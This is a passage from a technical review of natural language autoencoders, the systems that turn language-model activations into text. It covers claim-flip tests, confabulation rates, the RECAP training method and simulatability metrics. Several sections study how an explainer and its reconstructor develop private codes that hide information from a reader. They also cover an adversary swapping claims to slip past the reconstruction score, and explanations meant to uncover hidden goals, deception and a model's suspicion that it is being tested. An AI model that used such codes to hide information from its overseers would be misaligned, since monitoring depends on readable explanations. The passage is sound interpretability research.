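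Noise limits how low the threshold can be. When Dingeto measured flips that carried no real signal, 95% of them moved the score by less than 0.017, so 0.02 is about the lowest usable threshold.

Step 3 matters because an unreliable editor can distort the results. One commercial model made valid flips only 68.4% of the time. It also tended to rewrite the surrounding text, and these extra changes made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims. An open model, Gemma-4-12B, made valid flips 99.3% of the time. Masking the claim's words with neutral filler needs no editor, and its results agreed almost perfectly with those from the flips.

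Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims instead of flipping them. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

### What each test would miss

The next table shows how the tests respond to four things that a trained pair might rely on.

| What the pair relies on | Rewriting | Independent reader | Claim flip |
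|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between "large" and "big" | Score falls | Score is lower | No effect, because the claims stay the same |
| The order in which facts appear | Score falls only if the rewrite reorders them | Score is lower | No effect |
| Writing "a recipe" for stories about dogs | Score hardly changes | Score is lower | Score falls, although the claim is false |
| An invented quotation with the right subject and style | Score hardly changes if the rewrite keeps it | Score hardly changes | Score may fall, although the claim is false |

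The rewriting test misses swapped labels because a paraphrase preserves them. The independent reader would catch them, but it would miss any oddity that both readers inherited from the same base model.

The invented quotation helps outside models too, so it isn't a private code. The flip test alone can't distinguish it from the swapped label, so the test works best when combined with an independent reader. If a false claim affects the original reconstructor's output but not the independent reader's, the explainer and the original reconstructor are probably using it as a private signal.

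Flips also miss claims that other claims support. If an explanation mentions Paris, the Seine and the French president, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" may barely change the reconstruction, even though the reconstructor uses all three. Flipping several related claims together would help, but it wouldn't show which of them mattered.

### Flipping the claims of a released explainer

Dingeto applied the flip test to 1,517 specific claims that a language model had picked out of the Qwen explainer's texts. The explanations as a whole scored 0.84, but few of the claims made a detectable difference.

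| Threshold | Claims the reconstruction depends on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

At the middle threshold, that is about 32 claims. Dingeto calls the figure a lower bound because the reconstruction responds weakly even to information that is certainly present. In a control test based on reconstruction, the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flips were no more sensitive than that, the true share would be nearer 7.5% (2.1/0.28), and over 90% of the specific claims would still contribute nothing to the score.

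Many of the details seem to be missing from the activation. After correction for chance, a linear probe recovered about 6% of specific facts from a single activation, compared with about 18% for the general subject. Dingeto also took 316 false claims for which the true word was known and checked whether the target model's own output layer could recover that word. The true word was among the top 50 candidates 0.6% of the time at the layer the explainer reads and 10.1% of the time at layer 27. An explainer that read a later layer might therefore get a few more details right, but most details don't seem to be recoverable anywhere by these methods.

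In this explainer, the false details look more like filler around a correct gist than like signals. The warm start trained it to write specific descriptions, and it keeps producing specifics even when the activation doesn't supply any. A reader is better off trusting the subject of such an explanation and treating its names and quotations as guesses.

### Private codes in two invented worlds

With real text, it is hard to know what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore built two artificial settings in which every fact is known. In the first, a program writes stories from a template with five slots:

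- a name (20 options), a place (12) and an object (12), which come before the point where the activation is recorded;
- an activity (8) and an ending (8), which come after it.

The target model is a small transformer trained on 120,000 such stories. It reads from left to right, so the activation can't contain the activity or the ending. The second setting uses stories about marketplace purchases and varies the template and the recording point. In both settings, the explainer and reconstructor are language models with half a billion parameters. They start with supervised training on full descriptions of the stories. Then the reconstructor trains on the explainer's texts, and the explainer learns to imitate those of its own samples that give the best reconstructions.

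All five runs of this standard training, three on stories and two on the marketplace, developed private codes. The explainers scored between 0.71 and 0.86 and confidently filled in every slot. On the slots with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explainer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror, went on to paint and found a shell. The score was 0.94. Flipping "market" lowered it by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14, although all three words were false. Flipping "Mia", the only true detail, lowered it by 0.01.

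"Paint" is the most revealing of these, since the activation can't contain the activity. The supervised start still trains the explainer to fill the activity and ending slots, where it can be right only by luck. The words in those slots can therefore encode other information. Their 8 × 8 = 64 combinations can hold 6 bits, and the name, place and object together take only 11.5 bits to specify.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with an independent reader, one that had never seen the explainer's texts. On the slots with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. The independent reader's overall score was also 0.17 to 0.38 lower. It still depended on true claims, which a weak reader would not have done. The result held in three runs with an independent reader that had learned from differently worded templates, so unfamiliar phrasing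 alone doesn't explain it.

Besides using codes, the explainers often got facts wrong. In the marketplace, a probe could recover some facts from the activation 55–72% of the time, but the explanations stated them correctly only 15–26% of the time. The correct answer was often available, but training made the wrong words useful instead.

### RECAP and the target model

Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. The method is called RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It attaches simple linear predictors, or heads, to one layer while the target model is training. Each head tries to predict a chosen fact from the activation, such as the place in a story. The target model then minimises

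loss = (language-modelling loss) + w × (heads' prediction loss),

where w sets the weight of the second term. If the target model doesn't keep the place in a form that a head can read, its loss goes up. Because the heads and the model could develop private conventions of their own, Dingeto measures success with fresh probes that played no part in the training.

In the artificial settings, this worked almost perfectly. Fresh probes read the chosen facts with 100% accuracy in all five runs, and the target model's language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. When new explainers were trained on these target models, their explanations were nearly always correct about the chosen facts, and no codes appeared. The explanations still included false claims about what came after the recording point, but the reconstruction no longer depended on those claims.

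Dingeto argues that codes can't form under RECAP because the heads read the activation with no text in between. The heads do, but the explainer and reconstructor still communicate through text, so the recoding argument still applies to them. A more likely reason is that the supervised start now succeeds. When the place is easy to read from the activation, the explainer learns to write "forest" correctly from the examples. Reconstruction is then already nearly perfect, so changing the wording during reinforcement could improve it only slightly. Making a single slot readable was enough to prevent codes in all the slots, which doesn't fit this account well, though Dingeto tried this in only one scenario with one seed and didn't isolate a mechanism.

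Dingeto also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small model already pretrained on ordinary text. During another 500 million tokens of training, the heads predicted which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the last 64 tokens. The next table gives the results for fresh probes. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a case with the word higher than a case without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Target model | Probe AUC | Added loss (nats) |
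|---|---|---|
| Same training without heads | 0.77–0.80 | – |
| RECAP, 64 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.010 |
| RECAP, 512 words | 0.97–0.99 | 0.14–0.20 |

With 64 words, the drop in the probability the model gives the correct next token is too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, that probability is 13–18% lower on average, which few developers would accept. The training target also matters. In a first attempt with 512 words, the heads reduced their loss by always predicting that a rare word was absent, and the fresh probes showed no improvement in readability. Giving more weight to the cases where a word was present fixed this.

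Only part of the benefit carried over to the explanations. When an explainer for the RECAP model stated that a word had appeared, it was right 44–46% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 6% or less for the ordinary model. But at the lowest threshold, the reconstruction depended on 78% of the stated words, which means that many of the words it depended on were still false. The gap between the share of words that mattered to the reconstruction and the share that were true narrowed only from 42 to 33 percentage points. A probe that found as many of the words was right about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger explainer, a direct reward for true statements and several other changes, but none closed the difference.

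Since the probes are more accurate than the explanations, Dingeto suggests using them to check the explainer's claims. On the RECAP model, a probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, against 0.823 on the ordinary model. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that replaces a true word in an explanation with the false one that worsens the reconstruction score least. The penalty was about 87% smaller than for a random false word, so the score was nearly useless for detecting the substitution. The probe still detected these substitutions with an AUC of 0.952 on the RECAP model, but did no better than chance on the ordinary one.

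The RECAP model had no advantage on words that nobody had chosen in advance, which limits the method's use for open summaries. A probe can read the listed facts without an explainer. RECAP may be more useful for calibration, since an explainer that often gets the listed facts wrong probably shouldn't be trusted on the others.

An auditor can't add RECAP to a finished model without training it further, and the effect fades if fine-tuning continues without the heads. Probe AUC on the chosen words dropped from about 0.99 to 0.84 after 250 such steps, and was close to the ordinary model's level after 2,000. Applying the heads' loss at every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. A readable fact also may not influence what the model does. When Dingeto altered the activations at the recording point, the model's behaviour barely changed.

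Dingeto concludes that fixes which leave the target model unchanged don't help, but this is too broad. The evidence includes the failed reward for claims that matter to reconstruction, and a test in which picking the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%. However, Bazzani and Mossing got substantially more accurate claims from their 50 steps of training with a judge, without changing the target model. They measured whether claims were true of the text, while Dingeto rewarded claims that the reconstruction depends on, and an explainer can improve on one without improving on the other.

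### Whether released explainers use private codes

Researchers have demonstrated private codes in small synthetic settings but haven't found them in released natural language autoencoders. These findings are compatible because the synthetic settings make codes unusually easy to develop. In those settings, the explainer has to fill five slots, two of them with facts it has no way to determine, and it has nowhere else to put information about the activation. An explainer that writes hundreds of tokens of free text has plenty of room to convey the same information in words that keep their ordinary meaning. It also usually starts as a copy of its target model, whereas Dingeto's explainers had to learn to interpret a tiny, unrelated network.

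Pythia-160M's results fall somewhere in between. On the ordinary version, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the stated words, although only 6% were true. A private code would produce this pattern, but so would invented details that any reader would find suggestive. These figures also come from the reconstructor that trained with the explainer.

Most of the evidence on released explainers comes from rewriting their explanations, which can't detect swapped labels. The closest thing to a test with an independent reader is the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which one model's reconstructor was given another model's explanations and part of the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared. Differences between the two models may explain some of that loss. The rest could come from conventions shared only by an explainer and its own reconstructor, though such conventions probably don't carry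 most of the content.

The most informative test scores flips with both the original reader and an independent one, but Dingeto ran it only in the artificial settings. Running it on the Qwen pair would take one extra reconstructor, trained on descriptions from another source, since the 1,517 flips already exist. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to assume that a released explainer's words mostly have their ordinary meanings, but an explainer trained for longer or with a new recipe would need new tests.

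## Testing whether the explanation's claims are true

An explanation can use every word in its ordinary sense and still be wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an explainer for Qwen2.5-7B. The input passage says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The activation apparently conveyed that a real name belonged at this point, and perhaps how the name ended, and the explainer made up the rest. Researchers call such fluent falsehoods confabulations. Nothing in this example suggests that the explainer was using a private code.

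### Three kinds of claim and how to check them

Claims about the input are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare them with the transcript.

Claims about what the activation holds need a more careful definition. In Denamganaï's framework, an activation settles a claim if the claim is true of every run of the target model that could have produced that activation. A probe can test whether a fact is present, and Dingeto's probes ranked true claims above false ones fairly well even on an ordinary target model. But a probe needs labelled examples of the fact, and a linear probe can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly.

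A second check is to compare the explanations with sparse autoencoder features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between the two, but the explanations were often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for legal topics would fit an explanation that mentions "trademark" as well as one that mentions "copyright".

Researchers can also plant information in the target model and check whether the explanations mention it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with twelve versions of the Taboo models, each fine-tuned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying it. Explainers trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They didn't necessarily miss it at the others, since the activations at many positions may not contain the word. An explainer could also guess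 the word from the hints. Running the original model on the same transcript would help measure this guessing, because that model would see the same hints without having been fine-tuned on the secret.

Claims about what the model plans or intends are the hardest to check, because there is no record of a model's intentions. But some of them imply a prediction that an experiment can test. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had influenced the model. A judge had to determine from the explanation whether this had happened. The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and better explainers didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry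 little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

A claim that the model wants to mislead its user is harder still, because it is compatible with many different predictions.

### How often claims about the input are false

The usual way to measure confabulation is to have a language model split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the passage. Lek and colleagues label each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. Their judge must quote the exact words of the passage that justify a verdict of supported or contradicted. They applied this method to four explainers that Anthropic had released for open models.

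| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text these claims take up | Right continuation picked from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

For the last column, another language model was given only the explanation and had to choose the passage's real continuation from ten options. It nearly always chose correctly, so an explanation can be enough to identify the right passage even when most of its claims are unsupported.

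The measured error rates are probably somewhat too high. The judge is given only the text before the activation, so it would mark a correct claim about what the model is about to write as unsupported unless the passage implied it. The warm start trains explainers to make such claims. But invented names and quotations are common enough that this can't account for all the errors, and other measurements also show high error rates. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that in a small run on Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90% of specific claims, such as names and numbers, had no support in the input, even though FVE had more than doubled from 0.185 to 0.413.

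The effect of training on the error rate is less clear. The rate stayed roughly flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explainers for Claude models. But when Lek and colleagues used the same method to retrain explainers for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. Model size may explain the difference, since the Claude models are probably much larger, but the two teams also used different judges. Neither result suggests that more training on reconstruction will make the claims more accurate.

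An explainer can achieve a low error rate by being vague, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training. Developers should therefore report how specific the claims are as well as how many are true.

### Rules for reading an explanation

To examine the explainer for Claude Opus 4.6 more closely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from its explanations and grade each for truth and specificity. A claim could describe a theme ("content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records"), name an entity (a historical figure called Jungjong) or give a detail such as an alleged quotation. The passages supported themes more often than details. Most false claims were still related to the passage. For example, one explanation cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* when the passage was about Korean historical records but didn't include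 that source. The title is the Korean name for the dynasty's official annals, so a more lenient judge might have accepted the claim.

This supports the same rule as Dingeto's results, which is to trust an explanation's theme more than its details. Anthropic follows this rule in practice. But themes are more often true partly because they rule out less. Someone with the transcript usually knows the theme already, and a warning worth acting on is specific, such as that the model plans to delete a particular file.

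Repetition is a second guide to whether a claim is true. The researchers ran the explainer on the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. True claims recurred more often than false ones. Suppose that a quarter of all claims are true, roughly as in the two best rows of the table, and that 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones recur. Out of 100 claims, 15 true ones and 15 false ones would recur, so a recurring claim would have a 50% chance of being true, which is double the 25% for all claims but still too low to rely on much.

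Repeated claims aren't independent evidence. The same explainer wrote all ten explanations from similar activations, so it may well make the same mistake each time. True claims also don't always recur. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests with Taboo models, explanations mentioned the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, so an auditor who ignored claims that appeared only once could miss something important.

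The reconstructor is the weakest guide to whether a claim is true. In the deletion test described earlier, claims whose removal did a lot of damage to the reconstruction were only somewhat more likely to be true. Removing false claims related to the passage also did more damage than removing unrelated ones, so closeness to the subject may explain much of the effect. If an explainer has developed a private code, removing false words can even do more damage than removing true ones.

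All of this evidence concerns claims about the input, where readers need the rules least because they can check those claims against the transcript. Nobody has tested whether the rules also work for claims about the model's intentions.

### Identifying an activation and telling true from false

An explanation identifies an activation if a reader can use it to pick that activation out of a group. It discriminates if it helps a reader tell a true account of the activation from a nearly identical false one. Identification is much easier. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports a 95.7% success rate on its retrieval test, which measures only identification. Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, and a rough topic, a genre and the last few words could easily supply that.

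Denamganaï tested both abilities on a released explainer for Qwen2.5-7B, using activations from real chatbot conversations. The test of discrimination worked as follows:

1. Take the explainer's own explanation as the true account.
2. Have another language model change one claim, so that the new version asserts something that doesn't occur in the conversation.
3. Keep the rival only if a judge confirms that its meaning has changed, which happened for 48% of the rivals.
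4. Turn both accounts into activations with the reconstructor, and count a win for the original if it lands closer to the real activation.

In the identification test, the original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations, eight for each of 40 conversations. Against versions of itself with one claim changed, it won only 60.2% of comparisons over 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. Changing two or four claims didn't clearly raise the win rate.

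There is some sign of a real effect. When Denamganaï swapped single words without making sure that the result was false, the original won between 48.0% and 50.9% of the time, depending on how the words were chosen. But 35 conversations are too few to be sure, and it would take about 120 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%.

Changing a claim barely affects the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction almost at right angles to the existing error. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, which at that angle increases the error by only about 0.06 degrees. This matches the average increase for rival explanations with one false claim. Using the explanation of another conversation increases the error by 23.86 degrees. Light paraphrases that keep every claim the same increase it by 1.78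 degrees, so rewording a true explanation affects the reconstruction error far more than making one of its claims false with almost the same wording.

Denamganaï considers the result an upper bound on what a human could do, because the reconstructor was trained with the explainer and the test compares its output with the real activation, which no human reader sees. The bound is doubtful, since measuring only the angle may ignore useful information in the reconstructor's output. A small classifier trained on that output could tell original explanations from reworded ones with a score of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the angle. Nobody has yet tried the classifier on the false rivals.

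A more serious problem is that step 1 assumes the original explanation is true, which Denamganaï acknowledges is a strong assumption. Lek and colleagues' judge found support for only about 7% of the claims from what is probably the same explainer. If the original claim is false, changing "trademark" to "copyright" only replaces one falsehood with another, and even a perfect reader has to guess. Suppose a fifth of the edited claims were true before editing. A perfect reader would get those right and guess half of the rest correctly, for a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The observed score could therefore come from a poor reader, an explainer that is mostly wrong, or both, and the two problems call for different remedies.

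Lek and colleagues' test avoids this assumption. It pairs passages that share almost all their words but differ in the answer to one question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A language model has to identify who lent the book, first from the explanation of the right passage and then from that of the other. The score is the log ratio of the probabilities it assigns to the correct answer in the two cases. An explanation that mentions only that someone lent a book scores 0.

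Scores rose from about 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The right explanation then made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the wrong explanation did. Part of this difference arises because the wrong explanation misleads the reader, so the right one may be less informative than the ratio suggests. Training on reconstruction still seems to add some details that distinguish similar passages, but it also adds many false ones.

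### The argument that autoencoders identify without explaining

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, argues that the gap between the two abilities follows from the training objective. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An explanation is faithful if the activation really plays the role in producing the output that the explanation gives it.
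2. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
3. To rebuild an activation, a text has to pick out which activation it is, but doesn't have to describe its role.
4. A text can pick out the right activation and still describe its role wrongly.
5. A high score therefore doesn't show that the description of the role is right.

An explanation might contain two claims. The first is that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is all the reconstructor needs, deleting the second won't change the reconstruction. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class won't change it either, unless the new words happen to affect the reconstructor's output.

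The first premise is a definition, and the second follows from the formula for the score. The third is true but easy to overstate, because activations also differ in what the model is about to do. When a model is about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", mentioning that plan may be the shortest way to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld accept that words about an activation's role can earn reward this way, but only for where they move the reconstruction. So the score may provide some indirect evidence about roles, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is. The deletion experiments covered only claims about the input.

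Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the score as proof. They present explanations as hypotheses to check by other means, and they ran such checks in each of their case studies. Šekrst and Geld agree that this is good practice, but argue that it fails in the cases where people most want the tool, such as hidden goals and deliberate deception, because a production model provides no known truth to check against.

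Their main example is a model's unspoken suspicion that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, and explanations tended to mention testing less often, as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that merely registered artificial phrasing would respond the same way. The experiment supports the claim that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it doesn't show that it is a belief.

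This criticism is fair, but their own proposal suggests the situation is less hopeless. They recommend editing the part of the explanation that describes the role, then reconstructing an activation from both the original and the edited explanation. If the two reconstructions are the same, the score is no evidence for that part. If they differ, an experimenter can add the difference to the target model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as the edited description predicts. The test doesn't require a record of the model's intentions, so it can work on a production model. It still can't distinguish a belief from another state that would affect behaviour in the same way, but for many safety decisions the effect on behaviour matters more.

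Šekrst and Geld also want explainers to report the two parts in separate fields and mark any untested description of a role as a hypothesis. They want developers to publish the error rate for checkable claims and treat it as a minimum for the uncheckable ones. Separate fields would be easy to add and would make it harder to mistake fluency for evidence. The published error rate is a sensible starting point, but the rate for uncheckable claims could be lower, because an explainer could be better at describing plans than at recalling names.

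### Training and testing against rival accounts

Denamganaï proposes testing explainers against rival accounts that are as specific as the true one, because an explainer can score very well on FVE and retrieval while distinguishing true from false accounts at close to chance. Matching for specificity also prevents a vague account from being favored just because it is harder to contradict.

The same comparison could become part of training. One standard form of the loss is

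max(0, γ − s(true account) + s(best rival)),

where s is the reader's score for an account and γ is the margin by which the true account should win. With γ = 0.05, a true account that scores 0.90 and a rival that scores 0.89 give a loss of 0.04. The loss reaches 0 once the true account leads by 0.05. If this taught the reconstructor to react more strongly to a single wrong word, the explainer would lose more reward for writing one. Denamganaï suggests starting from released explainers but hasn't yet tried it.

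Such training needs accounts that are known to be true, so the explainer's texts can't be used. For claims about the input, developers can write true accounts from the transcript and then alter them to make false ones. The same model should paraphrase the true accounts and write the false ones, or the reader may learn to recognise the style of the false accounts instead of their errors. It also helps to check with a probe that the activation contains the fact, because if it doesn't, the training can only teach the networks to guess.

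The best way to test claims about the model's internal state is to cause that state. An experimenter can add a vector for a certain personality to the target's activations while it processes an unchanged transcript. The same text then accompanies two different internal states, so a reader given only the transcript can do no better than guess, and any accuracy above chance has to come from the activations. However, the altered activations may be unlike any in the explainer's training data. Fine-tuning the target to have a hidden goal is closer to the real problem, but the experimenter then has to confirm that the model acquired the goal.

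Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task instead. When all activations have length 1, the lowest average error a reconstructor can achieve is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose there are four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. The true explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right also average to zero. The error is still 2, so the explanation gets no credit for the information it adds.

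Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reader the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", "horizontal" now helps because it rules out "up". On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness from ordinary training, with a smaller increase in false claims and fewer writing defects. But its reward still depends on predicting the activation, so a false claim that improves the prediction can still be rewarded.

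## Testing whether an independent reader predicts better

An evaluator can test an explanation by giving all of it to a reader and measuring whether it helps the reader predict what the target model does. Researchers call this property simulatability. The test doesn't require checking each claim separately, so it can be used when nobody can verify some of the claims, as is the case for many claims about a model's plans. The reader has to be independent, because one that trained alongside the explainer might rely on a private code the two share.

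### The protocol

1. Run the target model on a set of inputs and record its outputs. Sample several outputs for each input and treat the most common one as the answer to predict.
2. Choose forward or counterfactual prediction. In forward prediction, the reader sees an input and predicts the target's output for it. In counterfactual prediction, the reader sees an input and the target's output, and predicts the output for a changed version of the input.
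3. Have the explainer write its explanation from the original run, without seeing the changed input.
4. Ask the reader for a prediction without the explanation.
5. Ask again with the explanation, keeping everything else the same. A model can start afresh, but a person will remember the first prediction.
6. Record for each case whether each prediction was right.

Repeated sampling matters because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises tests of explanations that treat a single run as definitive. If that run is unusual, the prediction of a reader who understood the target perfectly would be scored as wrong.

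Forward prediction suits explanations of activations recorded before the target answers, but an explanation can help just by stating the answer. "The model is about to answer B" makes the prediction easy but doesn't explain why the model would choose B. In counterfactual prediction, the reader already knows the original answer, so repeating it doesn't help. For example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that assesses two patients for heart disease and gives different answers, although only their ages differ. An explanation of the first answer would help a reader predict the second if it mentioned age, but not if it mentioned only chest pain.

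The changed input has to stay close to the original. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual prediction to language models and also used language models to write the changed questions. In one example, the target's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader can't predict the answer without the weight the target would assign to a dollar bill, which no explanation of the first answer would mention.

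Chen and colleagues measured readers' accuracy only when they had the explanation. Without a baseline, an accuracy of 71% could mean that the explanation helped, hurt or had no effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader makes predictions for 200 cases and gets 124 right without explanations and 142 right with them.

| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
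| Right without explanation | 112 | 12 | 124 |
| Wrong without explanation | 30 | 46 | 76 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 62% to 71%, a gain of 9 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = 0.09 / 0.38 = 0.24.

The explanations therefore removed 24% of the reader's errors. This normalised gain makes it easier to compare readers that start from different accuracies, but it becomes unstable when the starting accuracy is high. If a reader starts with four errors, fixing one of them produces a normalised gain of 25%.

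To test whether the gain could be luck, the evaluator should look only at the 42 cases where the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct. It corrected 30 wrong predictions and made 12 correct ones wrong. If explanations were equally likely to do either, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.8% by the exact McNemar test. A 95% interval for the gain runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points.

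A test that treated the two sets of predictions as coming from unrelated cases would put the probability of a gain this large arising by chance at about 6%, and the evaluator might wrongly dismiss the gain. Pairing the predictions also shows how often the explanations mislead the reader. If they had corrected 60 predictions but made 42 others wrong, the gain would still be 9 points, but the probability would be about 9% and the explanations would have misled the reader in about a fifth of all cases.

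The paired test assumes the cases are independent. If the 200 cases were ten variations on each of 20 inputs, one good explanation could correct the reader's predictions on ten cases at once. The evaluator should then estimate the uncertainty by resampling the 20 inputs, not the 200 cases.

The target's inconsistency also limits the gain if the evaluator scores single runs. Suppose the target gives its usual answer 90% of the time. A reader who knew every usual answer would get about 180 cases right, so the best possible improvement is 56 cases, and a gain of 18 is 32% of that. Mayne and colleagues estimated that knowing every usual answer would remove 77.8% of readers' errors about Qwen3-32B and 91.0% of those about Gemma-3-27B. The models' explanations removed about 35% in both cases, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

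### Explanations from another input or another model

An explanation might help the reader for reasons unrelated to its content, such as making the reader think for longer. The evaluator can check this by giving the reader an explanation of a different input, preferably one for which the target gave the same output. If the reader still gets 142 cases right, the gain didn't come from the content of the correct explanation.

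A stricter control replaces the target's explanation with one from another model. Any capable model can give sensible reasons for a diagnosis, which may help a reader predict what most models would do. Mayne and colleagues ran this control on self-explanations, using substitutes from models in other families that had given the same answer. The next table shows the share of errors removed, averaged over the top three models in each family.

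| Family of the target model | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and the 95% intervals for the differences exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no information about the target except its answer. Most of the benefit to the reader therefore came from a good argument for the answer, which doesn't require access to the target's reasoning.

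For an explainer that reads activations, the equivalent control is a capable model that is given the same transcript and asked to guess what the target is computing. If these guesses improve the reader's predictions as much as the explainer's explanations do, access to the activations has not helped the reader.

### Adjusting for leakage

Leakage occurs when an explanation helps only because it gives away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a metric that controls for it. An evaluator can test for leakage by giving a reader the explanation without the input. If the reader can already name the output, the explanation leaks. The evaluator then measures the gain separately for explanations that don't leak.

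The overall gain of 9 points in the example could break down like this:

| | Cases | Right without | Right with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation leaks | 60 | 36 | 54 | 30 points |
| Explanation doesn't leak | 140 | 88 | 88 | 0 points |

All of the gain comes from explanations that leak the answer. Reporting both rows is safer than averaging their gains with equal weight. Equal weighting keeps leaking explanations from dominating the result when they are common, but here they were in the minority, so it raises the average to 15 points, above the unadjusted gain.

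Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, found similar problems with the metric from Hase and colleagues. The metric is undefined if every explanation leaks, and it can be high even if all but one leak.

The check for leaks is also unreliable when there are only two possible outputs, because a reader with no information will guess correctly half the time. Counting only confident guesses reduces this problem. Even then, an explanation can both leak the output and be informative, so the evaluator can't be sure how much of the gain in the first row comes from the leak.

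### The student test

Pruthi and colleagues' reader is a student that learns to imitate the target. To avoid leakage, the student sees explanations during training but not at test time.

1. Record the target's outputs on a set of training inputs.
2. Train one student on the inputs and outputs alone.
3. Train a second student on the same inputs and outputs, with an explanation of each output.
4. Test both students on new inputs without explanations, and compare how often they agree with the target.

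In this test, an explanation can help the student with inputs it hasn't seen if it reveals how the target decides. An explanation that only repeats the output is useless, because the student already has it.

In the main experiment, the target was a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The explanations highlighted the 10% of words that a given method scored as most important. Some students had to pay attention to the highlighted words, and others had to predict the highlights as well as the output. With 2,000 examples and no highlights, a student of the first kind agreed with the target on 92.6% of new reviews. Highlights based on the target's own attention raised this to 95.2%, removing about a third of the disagreements.

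Pruthi and colleagues also tried to cheat their own test. They highlighted the first 10% of the words in each positive review and the next 10% in each negative one. These highlights would reveal the answer to anyone who saw them at test time, but the same student's agreement fell to 88.3%. With 4,000 examples, a weaker student's agreement rose from 71.1% to 77.4%, but random highlights also raised it to 75.8%, and both gains mostly disappeared with 8,000 examples. Random explanations are therefore a useful control in this test too.

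The same method could work for written explanations, with the student learning to write the explanation as well as predict the output. But the student would then train on the explainer's texts and could learn a private code, so its improvement wouldn't show that the useful information is in plain language.

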